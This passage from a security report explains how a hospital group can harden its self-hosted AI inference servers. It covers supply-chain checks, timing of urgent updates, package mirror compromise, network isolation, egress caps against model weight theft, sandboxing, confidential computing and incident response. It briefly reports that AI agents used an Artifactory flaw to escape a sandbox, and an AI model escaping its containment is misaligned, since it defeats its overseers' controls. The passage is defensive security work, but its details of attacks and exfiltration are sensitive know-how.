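Once staff have chosen a version, they need to check that they install the right file. A lock file can record a hash for each package as well as its version. The installer recomputes the hash of each download and refuses any file that differs. A matching hash proves that the file is the same one that someone locked earlier, but not that it is safe. For example, anyone who created a lock file at 11:00 UTC on 24 March 2026 could have recorded the hash of the malicious LiteLLM release.

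Build provenance is a build service's signed statement of the source repository, commit and build process used to produce a file. It lets an operator detect a package that someone uploaded from outside that service, but only if the project routinely publishes these statements and the operator rejects packages without one.

As with model signing, a signature identifies who signed a file but doesn't show that its contents are safe. The LiteLLM malware of October, for example, had a valid signature. Patch Day Alert's *Two supply chain poisonings, a cPanel root escalation* (2026) describes a malicious release of Nx Console, a code editor plugin, that attackers also published under a trusted identity.

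| Check | What it proves | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash in an older lock file | Nobody has changed the file since someone locked it | Blocks the malware | Blocks the malware |
| Provenance | Which source and process produced the file | Would have blocked it, if LiteLLM had published provenance and the operator required it | Would probably have passed |
| Signature | The key holder signed the file | Would have blocked it, if LiteLLM had signed its packages and the operator checked | Passed on the container images |

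None of these checks examines what the code does. vLLM 0.14.0 was a genuine release, so it would have passed all of them despite its video flaw. Comparing a package's contents with the public source takes more work, but it would have revealed the extra .pth file in March.

### Updating quickly or waiting

An operator who installs every release at once will sometimes install malware, and one who always waits will sometimes leave a known flaw open for too long. The incidents so far give some idea of the times involved:

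| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Malicious Nx Console available | Up to 36 minutes |
| Malicious LiteLLM available, March | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Malicious LiteLLM available, October | About 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Malicious Telnyx available | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Malicious torchtriton available | About 5 days |
| First attack on an LMDeploy decoy after disclosure | 12 hours 31 minutes |
| First attack on a Langflow decoy after disclosure | About 20 hours |

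Let q be the chance that a new release contains malware that someone will discover within d days. Let a be the daily chance of an attack through the flaw that the release fixes. If both would do similar harm, waiting d days is the better choice when

q > d × a.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one release in 10,000 is malicious and the hospital waits seven days before installing each one. Waiting is then better only if the daily chance of attack through an unpatched flaw is below one in 70,000. The chance is far higher for a flaw that strangers can reach and already know how to exploit. If a release fixes nothing that affects the hospital, the chance is zero and waiting does not make the hospital less secure.

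The hospital could turn this into a rule. An update is urgent if an advisory published separately from the release names a flaw that meets two conditions:

- The running system has the affected version, with the affected feature turned on.
- Someone the hospital does not trust could use the flaw to run code, take over accounts or read private data.

When an update is urgent, staff immediately turn off the affected feature or block access to it. They hold the fixed version for six hours, test it on a machine without credentials or patient data, and install it within a day. They hold every other release for at least seven days and then install it with the monthly updates.

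A six-hour delay is longer than the Telnyx malware was available, but only about half the time before the LMDeploy attack. A seven-day delay would also have covered torchtriton. These are only the cases in which someone noticed the malware, and malware that is harder to detect could go unnoticed for longer than either delay.

Under the rule, the vLLM video flaw requires different responses from two departments, even though its severity score was 9.8 in both cases. The hospital group's main model accepts only text, so installing version 0.14.1 could have waited for the monthly update. A department analysing endoscopy videos would have had to stop accepting videos at once and update within a day. If the group later switched its main server to a model that accepts video, the update would become urgent that day. Staff therefore have to repeat the decision whenever they change a setting or a model.

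No advisory gave the hospital a reason to install LiteLLM 1.82.7 or 1.82.8, so it would have waited and avoided the March malware. Version 1.83.0, which fixed the gateway's code-execution flaw, is a harder case because it appeared only six days after the malicious releases. The update counts as urgent under the rule because many people and applications hold gateway keys. Staff would have cancelled the keys they could do without and used the six hours to compare the package with its public source.

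LiteLLM's developers were hurrying to release fixes in October, so an operator might have rushed to install version 1.107.0. The rule would have delayed it for a week unless a separate advisory had named it as a fix. Even if it had been treated as urgent, it would have been gone before the six-hour wait ended. This is a weak test of the rule because the same incidents helped to set the waiting times. The rule is mainly useful because it makes staff name the flaw they are fixing before they rush an update.

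After an update, staff should make a new SBOM from the running container, because a server may still be using the old image. For the video flaw, they would check that both the vLLM and OpenCV versions had changed. They should also look for signs of an earlier break-in, which CISA's directive requires US agencies to do in the most dangerous cases.

### GPU servers and isolated sites

Updating an inference server within a day can be difficult. vLLM's compiled code needs a particular version of PyTorch, which needs a particular version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. CUDA needs a sufficiently recent driver. A container can include its own PyTorch and CUDA, but all containers on a machine share the host's driver. If a fixed version of vLLM needs a newer driver, staff may have to stop every job on the machine, including a training run that has been going for two days.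 If staff keep the driver current through routine maintenance, an urgent fix usually requires only a new container.

The new version may also answer differently. Changes in the GPU code affect how the server rounds numbers, and a change in a default setting or in the handling of chat templates can affect answers more. Staff therefore need a fixed set of questions to run before and after each update. If an update spoiled 1% of answers, a set of 180 questions, as many as Hokkaido's developers wrote for their test, would include at least one spoiled answer with a probability of

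1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 84%.

If the test goes badly, staff can return to the old container, with the vulnerable feature still off, while they find the cause.

A system inside a closed network, like Hokkaido's, cannot download anything itself. Its staff have to bring each fix in:

1. On a connected machine, they download every file named in the lock file, including transitive dependencies, and the container image.
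2. They check the hashes, signatures and provenance, and hold the files for the chosen time.
3. They carry the files across on a removable drive or through a one-way link, with a signed list of hashes.
4. Inside the closed network, they check the list again before copying the files to an internal package server.
5. After testing and installation, they export a new SBOM.

Staff outside the site can check the components listed in the exported SBOM against new advisories every day without connecting to the site. A scanner inside would need a fresh copy of the vulnerability database just as often. The SBOM contains no patient data, but an attacker could use it to choose which flaws to try, so it should not be public.

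Isolation keeps attackers on the internet from reaching the server's ports, but a malicious video or referral letter can still arrive through normal hospital work. The site therefore needs a way to import an urgent fix within a day, in addition to its monthly updates.

### When the package mirror is the target

An internal package server, or mirror, can enforce the waiting time for everyone. JFrog Artifactory is a widely used program for running one. However, an attacker who controls the server can send malware to every machine that trusts it.

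On 28 August 2026 JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-82329, a flaw that let anyone who could connect to a default installation of Artifactory become an administrator without logging in. JFrog's *Potential authentication bypass leading to administrative access in Artifactory* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.8. Fixed versions for six release series were available the same day, but attacks began on 31 August. A public exploit followed on 1 September, and on 2 September the content delivery company Fastly counted about 406,000 attempts to exploit the flaw across its network, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Chain JFrog Artifactory Flaws to Gain Admin Control and Plant Backdoors* (2026). Also on 2 September, CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue and gave federal agencies until 5 September to fix it.

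On 31 August, attackers broke into a mirror run by OpenInfra Europe, which supports open-source projects for data centres. Staff discovered the breach on 15 September, when the server refused access to a legitimate user. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* that OpenInfra Europe told everyone who had downloaded files between 28 August and 15 September to remove them and treat them as potentially compromised. At the end of September it still did not know the full extent of the breach, so the warning is not evidence that attackers altered any package, but users still had to replace more than two weeks of downloads.

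*JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day* (Bissett, 2026) notes that JFrog's advisory covers only supported series and leaves open whether 7.104 and older are vulnerable. But the CVE record, which JFrog also supplied, lists every version before 7.111.21 as affected. Operators of old versions should follow the record and move to a newer series. Version 7.111.21 was only a temporary option because support for the 7.111 series ended on 23 October.

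Attackers also combined two other Artifactory flaws on servers that lacked earlier updates. One flaw gave an outsider a token with few rights, and the other let them exchange it for an administrator's token. In some cases the attackers had a new administrator account within five minutes. They left such accounts and backdoors on the servers, and a late update would not remove either.

An attacker may not need to change a package. *JFrog Artifactory Flaws Enable Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two flaws that Oligo Security found in Artifactory, both of which let users alter the information it stores about packages. One involved the index that installers use to look up which packages exist and where to find them. The other gave access to a protected area whose contents include signing keys for JavaScript packages. If a hospital gets both a package and the key for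 checking it from the same mirror, an intruder on that mirror may be able to replace both.

The hospital should therefore keep its lock files and public keys somewhere the mirror's administrators cannot change them. Hashes recorded from the original source would expose a package that someone had altered on the mirror. They would not reveal tampering in a new package whose first hash came from the compromised mirror. The hospital should also list Artifactory itself in the SBOM and get its updates directly from JFrog.

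### Flaws found by AI systems

AI systems now find flaws in this software too. According to The Stack, OpenAI's agents found an earlier Artifactory flaw, CVE-2026-66384, and used it to escape a sandbox. NVD scored the flaw at only 5.3, yet it was in the KEV catalogue 15 days after JFrog disclosed it. An operator who updated only for high scores would have left it unpatched. In a post about its work with OpenAI on newly discovered flaws, JFrog (2026) argues that fixing flaws quickly has become essential.

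CISA gave AI as one reason for its June directive. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the agency pointed to AI's effect on the number of flaws found and to the shorter time left to fix them. In its own notice, CISA says more cautiously that AI "may further narrow" the time between a fix and an attack, and it gives no measurement.

Organisations were already slow to fix known flaws. Tenable quotes Verizon's findings that they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time for a complete fix rose to 43 days. These figures cover all kinds of software and do not isolate the effect of AI, but they suggest that many organisations would struggle if the number of advisories rose sharply.

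The MONAI Label attack is a more direct example. The agents began writing files on the server within minutes, while operators waited weeks for a fix they could install. One case does not show how long attacks and fixes take on average. Developers can use the same AI tools to find flaws before attackers do, but a hospital benefits only once someone packages, tests and installs the fix, which still takes days or weeks.

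Sorting vulnerabilities by urgency also matters more as more are found. If a hospital's findings rose from 1,000 to 3,000 a month and 1% were urgent, as at the agency CISA examined, urgent fixes would rise from ten to 30 a month, which staff could manage even though they couldn't fix all 3,000.

### Official guidance and legal duties

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The law covers "products with digital elements" sold in the EU, including software. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A final report on a flaw is due within 14 days after a fix is available. The reports go to national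 cybersecurity teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, so a hospital using the product may not hear of the flaw at once.

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a company that sells a product containing vLLM may have to report a flaw in it. A hospital that only uses vLLM is not its manufacturer, so NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* is too broad when it states that "all entities" must now report. The law also covers open-source stewards, organisations that support the development of open-source software. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says they must report to the extent that they are involved in developing a product. Their duty appears to start later than the manufacturers', because ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes it with the words "once applicable". The Act also requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation,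 and its full product rules apply from December 2027.

CISA's directive requires US federal civilian agencies to adopt its deadlines by 7 December 2026, but does not directly bind contractors, hospitals or other private organisations. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that a three-day limit assumes a fix exists. Wiley says this limit applies when the answers to all four of CISA's questions indicate danger. Tenable reads it more broadly, as covering any flaw in the KEV catalogue that gives total control, even on an internal machine. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has made matching rules mandatory from the same date.

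US agencies do not have to demand SBOMs from their suppliers. OMB's 2026 memorandum *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* withdrew the earlier government-wide rules on how suppliers vouch for the security of their software. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software, and their contracts may include a right to request an SBOM. CISA's minimum elements for SBOMs create no new requirements, and the G7's guidance for AI systems is voluntary.

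When a hospital buys a product that contains an inference server, it can use the same contractual approach and ask for an SBOM with each release, a VEX statement for serious flaws and a deadline for fixes. It has no such contract with the volunteers and companies behind the open-source software it downloads for free, so its own staff have to track, check and update those components.

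## Limiting what a compromised component can reach

Fast updating cannot help when no fix is available, as with MONAI Label. A hospital has to assume that an intruder will sometimes control one component, and set up the others so that this gives the intruder little further access. Suppose the hospital group redesigns its deployment this way, running its components in containers on its own Kubernetes cluster.

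### Addresses and allowed routes

A service used only by programs on the same machine should listen on 127.0.0.1, as OpenVINO recommends for local use of its model server. Services that other machines need should listen on a private address. Staff then have to check which address each running program is listening on, since SGLang and others have ignored the setting. According to vLLM's security guide, PyTorch's coordination service listens on every interface by default, even when vLLM runs on a single machine. A firewall on that machine should therefore block all incoming connections except those to the web interface and those from other workers to the internal ports.

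Doctors connect through the reverse proxy, which checks their login. A second proxy in front of vLLM forwards only requests to routes on a short allowlist. The group's chat application needs two routes, one for chat and one that lists the models. An allowlist is safer than a blocklist because new vLLM versions and plugins can add routes that a blocklist doesn't cover.

Someone using one doctor's account can also learn something about another doctor's questions. vLLM reuses cached work when two prompts begin the same way, so a correct guess at the beginning of someone else's prompt gets a faster first token (CVE-2025-46570). According to vLLM's guide, researchers could tell a cached beginning from an uncached one almost perfectly with only eight tokens. The application can prevent this by attaching a secret random value, called a cache salt, to each request. vLLM shares cached work only between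 requests with the same salt, so giving each department its own salt prevents leaks between departments and preserves some of the speed.

### Separate networks

The group puts serving, retrieval and training on separate networks and permits only the connections each component needs:

| Component | Network | May open connections to |
|---|---|---|
| Web front end and chat application | Serving | Gateway, embedding model, vector database, staff directory |
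| Gateway | Serving | Inference server, approved commercial providers |
| Inference server | Serving | Its own workers |
| Vector database | Retrieval | Its own storage |
| Ingestion program | Retrieval | Document export, embedding model, vector database |
| Trainer | Training | Approved dataset, its own folder in the artifact store |
| Monitoring server | Management | Performance ports of the other components |

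An intruder who compromises vLLM can no longer connect to Milvus and copy 10 million passages, but can still read the passages that arrive in prompts. A single job checks the signatures of finished adapters and moves them from training to serving.

In Kubernetes, staff write these permissions as network policies. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* explains that a policy has no effect unless the cluster has a network plugin that enforces it. Most plugins also ignore policies for containers that use the host machine's network, which some operators choose for GPU workers because it is faster. Those machines also need an ordinary firewall. The only reliable check is to try a forbidden connection, for example from vLLM to Milvus, and confirm that it fails.

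### Blocking and capping outgoing traffic

The inference server and the vector database don't need the internet once staff have copied the models to local disk, so the group blocks all their outgoing connections except those in the table. This also blocks name lookups, which staff have to permit separately. They should allow lookups only of internal names, because the torchtriton malware sent stolen data inside lookups of external names.

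Replies to permitted requests still get through, and an intruder could hide data in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every message leaving an inference server match an incoming request, so that an intruder could not send data out unprompted. A cap on total outbound traffic would also limit how much an intruder could hide in replies. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method.

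In May 2025 Anthropic listed limits on outgoing bandwidth among its protections for model weights, along with a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for hardware that enforces a bandwidth cap based on the model's size, so that the cap holds even if nobody notices a theft.

A cap on outbound data does less for a hospital, where restricting where traffic can go matters more than restricting how much. Suppose the group's model sends 20,000 answers a day of 5 kB each, or 100 MB in total, and staff set the cap at 200 MB a day. Sending out the 140 GB of base weights would take 700 days, but the 1 GB adapter would take five days and the 58 MB of training letters about seven hours. Even for large weights the cap needs a wide margin, because Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed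 a small model 16-fold with little loss of quality. They also found that a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights, is a cheap way to trace a stolen copy.

### Containers and credentials

Each container should run under an ordinary account instead of root, with the weights mounted read-only. Neither measure slows the GPU. However, a read-only mount does not protect the copy of the weights in GPU memory. A caller can change that copy through one of vLLM's open routes unless the proxy blocks that route.

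vLLM also needs one folder it can write to, where it caches compiled GPU code. It loads this code without checking that nobody has altered it, so anyone who can write to the folder may be able to run code in the server. The group gives each server its own cache folder and lets no other account write there.

When vLLM runs across machines through Ray, it copies the main process's environment variables to every worker, except for a few and any that the operator excludes. This can spread credentials further than staff intend. An intruder on one worker might find a storage key that only the main process needed. The group keeps such keys out of environment variables and removes the Hugging Face token after the download.

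Credentials should also expire quickly. In the October LiteLLM attack, one-hour credentials would have expired before the attacker's first known tests. But an intruder who is still inside can steal the replacements. Keys to commercial models often have no expiry date, so they need spending limits. Short-lived credentials also complicate training. A 58-hour run with one-hour credentials must renew them dozens of times, and a failed renewal could prevent it from uploading a checkpoint. The trainer should keep each checkpoint on local disk until the upload succeeds.

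### Stronger sandboxes

gVisor makes it harder to escape from a container by putting a second, smaller kernel between the program and the host's own. *Caging the Agents* (2026), on AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20% to 40% to the time for reading files in sequence. Those agents called models hosted elsewhere, so the figures do not cover GPU work. If the file figure held for model weights, a 70-second load would take 14 to 28 seconds longer, once per start.

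According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, the slowdown is negligible for programs whose speed is limited by the GPU, because gVisor passes approved commands straight to NVIDIA's driver. For the same reason, gVisor protects much less well against flaws in that driver. It supports only certain GPUs and driver versions, and may not work with GPUs on Kubernetes outside Google's service. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns against having sandboxed containers take turns on one GPU, because the GPU does not fully isolate them.

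Kata Containers gives each set of containers a small virtual machine with its own kernel, but this makes GPU allocation less flexible. According to NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers*, all the GPUs on a machine must go to one virtual machine. The group's model needs only two 80 GB GPUs, so on an eight-GPU server the other six would be idle unless other work in the same virtual machine used them.

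The hospital group can use gVisor for programs that don't need a GPU, including the gateway and the document parsers. It can also convert uploaded images and videos to a simple format in a gVisor container with no network access, so vLLM never decodes the original file. Kata suits an inference server that already uses a whole machine.

### Encryption and confidential computing

As with the vector database, encryption at rest protects the adapter if someone steals a drive, but not if an intruder gets into vLLM, because vLLM has to read the file.

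Confidential computing protects data in use by having the processor encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system and administrators never receive. Intel's version is TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA extends the protection to its GPUs. In a process called attestation, the hardware signs a report of the software it loaded, and another computer can check that report before sending any data.

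This would help the group if an intruder escaped from another container and took over the host. It would not help against a malicious video, because the attacker's code would run inside the protected machine with vLLM's own access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) likewise says that the technology protects the environment but not the program in it, and that attestation shows which code loaded but not whether the code is correct.

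With confidential computing on, calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed, but traffic between the processor and the GPU is slower because it has to pass through an encrypted staging area. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. A simulated step of text generation with about 181 commands took 2.4 times as long as it did without confidential computing when the program sent the commands one by one, but only 4% longer when it recorded the sequence and replayed it with a single command.

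The slowdown therefore depends heavily on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models on an older GPU. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, and Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, tested newer ones:

| Source | GPU | Work | Throughput lost |
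|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Serving, well configured | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Serving, standard software | 30–40% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Serving | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Full fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B | 21.0% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Adapter training, Llama 3.3 70B | 29.7% |

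All three teams work for companies that specialize in confidential computing, and none of these tests checked whether the protection works. Adapter training slows down more than full fine-tuning because it does less computation per step, while much of the communication stays the same. With a 29.7% loss of throughput, a 58-hour run would take about 83 hours.

A hospital using vLLM should at first expect the higher figures for serving performance loss. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss in one test by changing a single setting, and used a modified loader to cut the loading time of a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4. Verma and Drean found that vLLM could take more than twice as long per token when it had few users. If tokens normally arrive every 20 milliseconds, doubling the interval to 40 would still deliver text faster than people can read it.

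Known attacks on this technology mostly require access to the machine. The processor encrypts the same data at the same address identically every time, so an observer can recognise repeated values. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted traffic. They used the repetitions to extract Intel attestation keys, which let them run GPU work without any protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation.

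Intel says it cannot fix this with a microcode update, and both Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside what their products protect against. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that tightly guarded sites, such as cloud data centres, resist these attacks better. A hospital's server room may be open to maintenance staff and outside contractors, so on-premise machines need locked racks, and staff should investigate any unexplained shutdown. The system that hands out decryption keys should also accept only processors the hospital has registered, as Chuang and colleagues suggest. Locks do not prevent software attacks, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the root of AMD's attestation keys with software alone on first-generation SEV-SNP processors.

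Confidential computing makes most sense for the group if an outside company administers its servers. Otherwise, separating networks and blocking outgoing traffic address more likely attacks and cost less.

### Five controls against five cases

The ratings below are this report's analysis. "Login" means the component's own login or API key. "Private network" means that only the components that need a port can reach it, and users connect through the proxy. "Locked versions" means versions and hashes that staff recorded before the attack.

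| Case | Login | Private network | Blocked egress | Non-root container | Locked versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM media flaw | Does not help: one route skips the key | Limits: keeps strangers out, but a user can still submit a video | Limits: blocks linked videos, but not uploaded ones | Limits: protects the host better, but not prompts or the adapter | Does not help: the genuine release has the flaw |
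| LMCache | Does not help: the port has no login | Limits: only workers can connect, but an intruder may control one | Limits: the code cannot call out, but data can return over the attacker's connection | Limits: the official image ran as root | Does not help: the genuine release has the flaw |
| Chroma | Does not help: the model runs before the check | Limits: an intruder in the chat application can still connect | Stops: the server cannot download the malicious model | Limits: protects the host better, but not the passages | Does not help: the genuine release has the flaw |
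| Milvus port 9091 | Does not help: the login does not cover this port | Stops: only the monitoring server can connect | Does not help: data leaves in replies | Does not help: the attacker uses Milvus's normal functions | Does not help: the genuine release has the flaw |
| LiteLLM releases | Does not help: the operator installs the malware | Does not help: the operator's machine downloads it | Limits: stolen keys cannot reach the attacker's server, but the malware runs | Does not help: the gateway's account can read the keys | Stops: the installer keeps the older version |

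The private network, blocked egress or both help in each of the five cases, so the hospital group should set up these two controls first. Two of the "stops" ratings are conditional. Blocked egress fails for Chroma if the server can reach an internal mirror that fetches any model on request, and the Milvus rating assumes that the monitoring server is secure.

The login column makes logins look less useful than they are, because several of these flaws are in the login itself. A working login would have kept strangers out of the open Ray clusters and Ollama servers that attackers have used.

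### Signs of an intrusion

A flawed program may leave no trace of an attack in its own logs. The Hacker News noted that JFrog's advisory on LMCache gave operators no way to tell whether someone had already attacked a server. The group therefore also records events outside the programs. The proxy logs the account, route, time and size of each request, but not its text. The operating system logs which programs each container starts, which files it opens and where it connects.

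Inference servers do a narrow range of things, so some events stand out:

| Component | Event | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Inference server | It starts a shell or a download tool | An intruder is running commands |
| Inference server | It reads the whole adapter file again without restarting | An intruder is copying it |
| Inference server | It crashes repeatedly after media requests | Someone is testing a memory flaw |
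| GPU | It is busy while no requests are waiting | Mining or stolen computing time |
| Vector database | One account reads thousands of passages without searching | An intruder is copying records |
| Chroma | It downloads a model, then rejects the request | Someone is using the model-loading flaw |
| Gateway | A new administrator or a changed provider address appears | Someone is collecting keys |
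| Trainer | A new .pth file or an unscheduled job appears | A malicious package or a stolen account |

Some of these have harmless causes. For example, vLLM may run a compiler while it starts up, so an alert on every new program would go off at each restart. A shell that opens long after startup is much harder to explain as normal behavior.

Daily totals of outgoing traffic are more useful than its speed. A thief sending data at an inconspicuous 1 Mbit/s would move 10.8 GB in a day, more than 100 times the 100 MB the group's server normally sends. A blocked connection from the inference server is also a strong warning sign, but Kubernetes has no standard way to log one, so the group needs a network plugin or firewall that does.

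The group can also plant a fake password in a few stored passages, much as Dragos did with prompts. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the password, so any attempt to use it shows that someone has read the database.

Stronger sandboxes make some of this monitoring harder. A monitor on the host detects little of what happens inside a Kata or confidential virtual machine, so staff have to run another monitor inside the virtual machine.

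### Responding to an intrusion

Suppose an alert reports that the vLLM container has started a shell. Staff could respond as follows:

1. They disconnect the machine at a firewall or switch but leave it running, because the attacker's code may exist only in memory. A new Kubernetes policy is not enough, since some plugins leave existing connections open. Doctors go back to searching the records themselves.
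2. They save a copy of the memory and logs. The copy contains patient data and needs the same protection as the records.
3. From a different machine, they revoke and replace every credential the container could read, starting with those that can create accounts or start containers. They also look for accounts and keys the intruder may have created.
4. They rebuild the server from a locked image with the fix installed, or with the vulnerable feature off. They delete vLLM's cache folder instead of restoring it, because an altered cache could let the intruder back in.
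5. They compare the hashes of the base weights, adapter, configuration and chat template with the signed list, which they keep on another system.
6. They check the authentication codes on the stored passages and compare the database with the original documents to find deletions.

The logs should also show which patients' data passed through the server while the intruder was there, which the data protection officer will need to know. If the logs are inconclusive, the hospital has to assume the intruder saw every prompt since the earliest sign of the break-in.

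If staff cannot tell which passages the intruder changed, they can delete the collection and index the original documents again. At 500 passages a second, indexing 10 million would take less than six hours, probably less time than investigating them.
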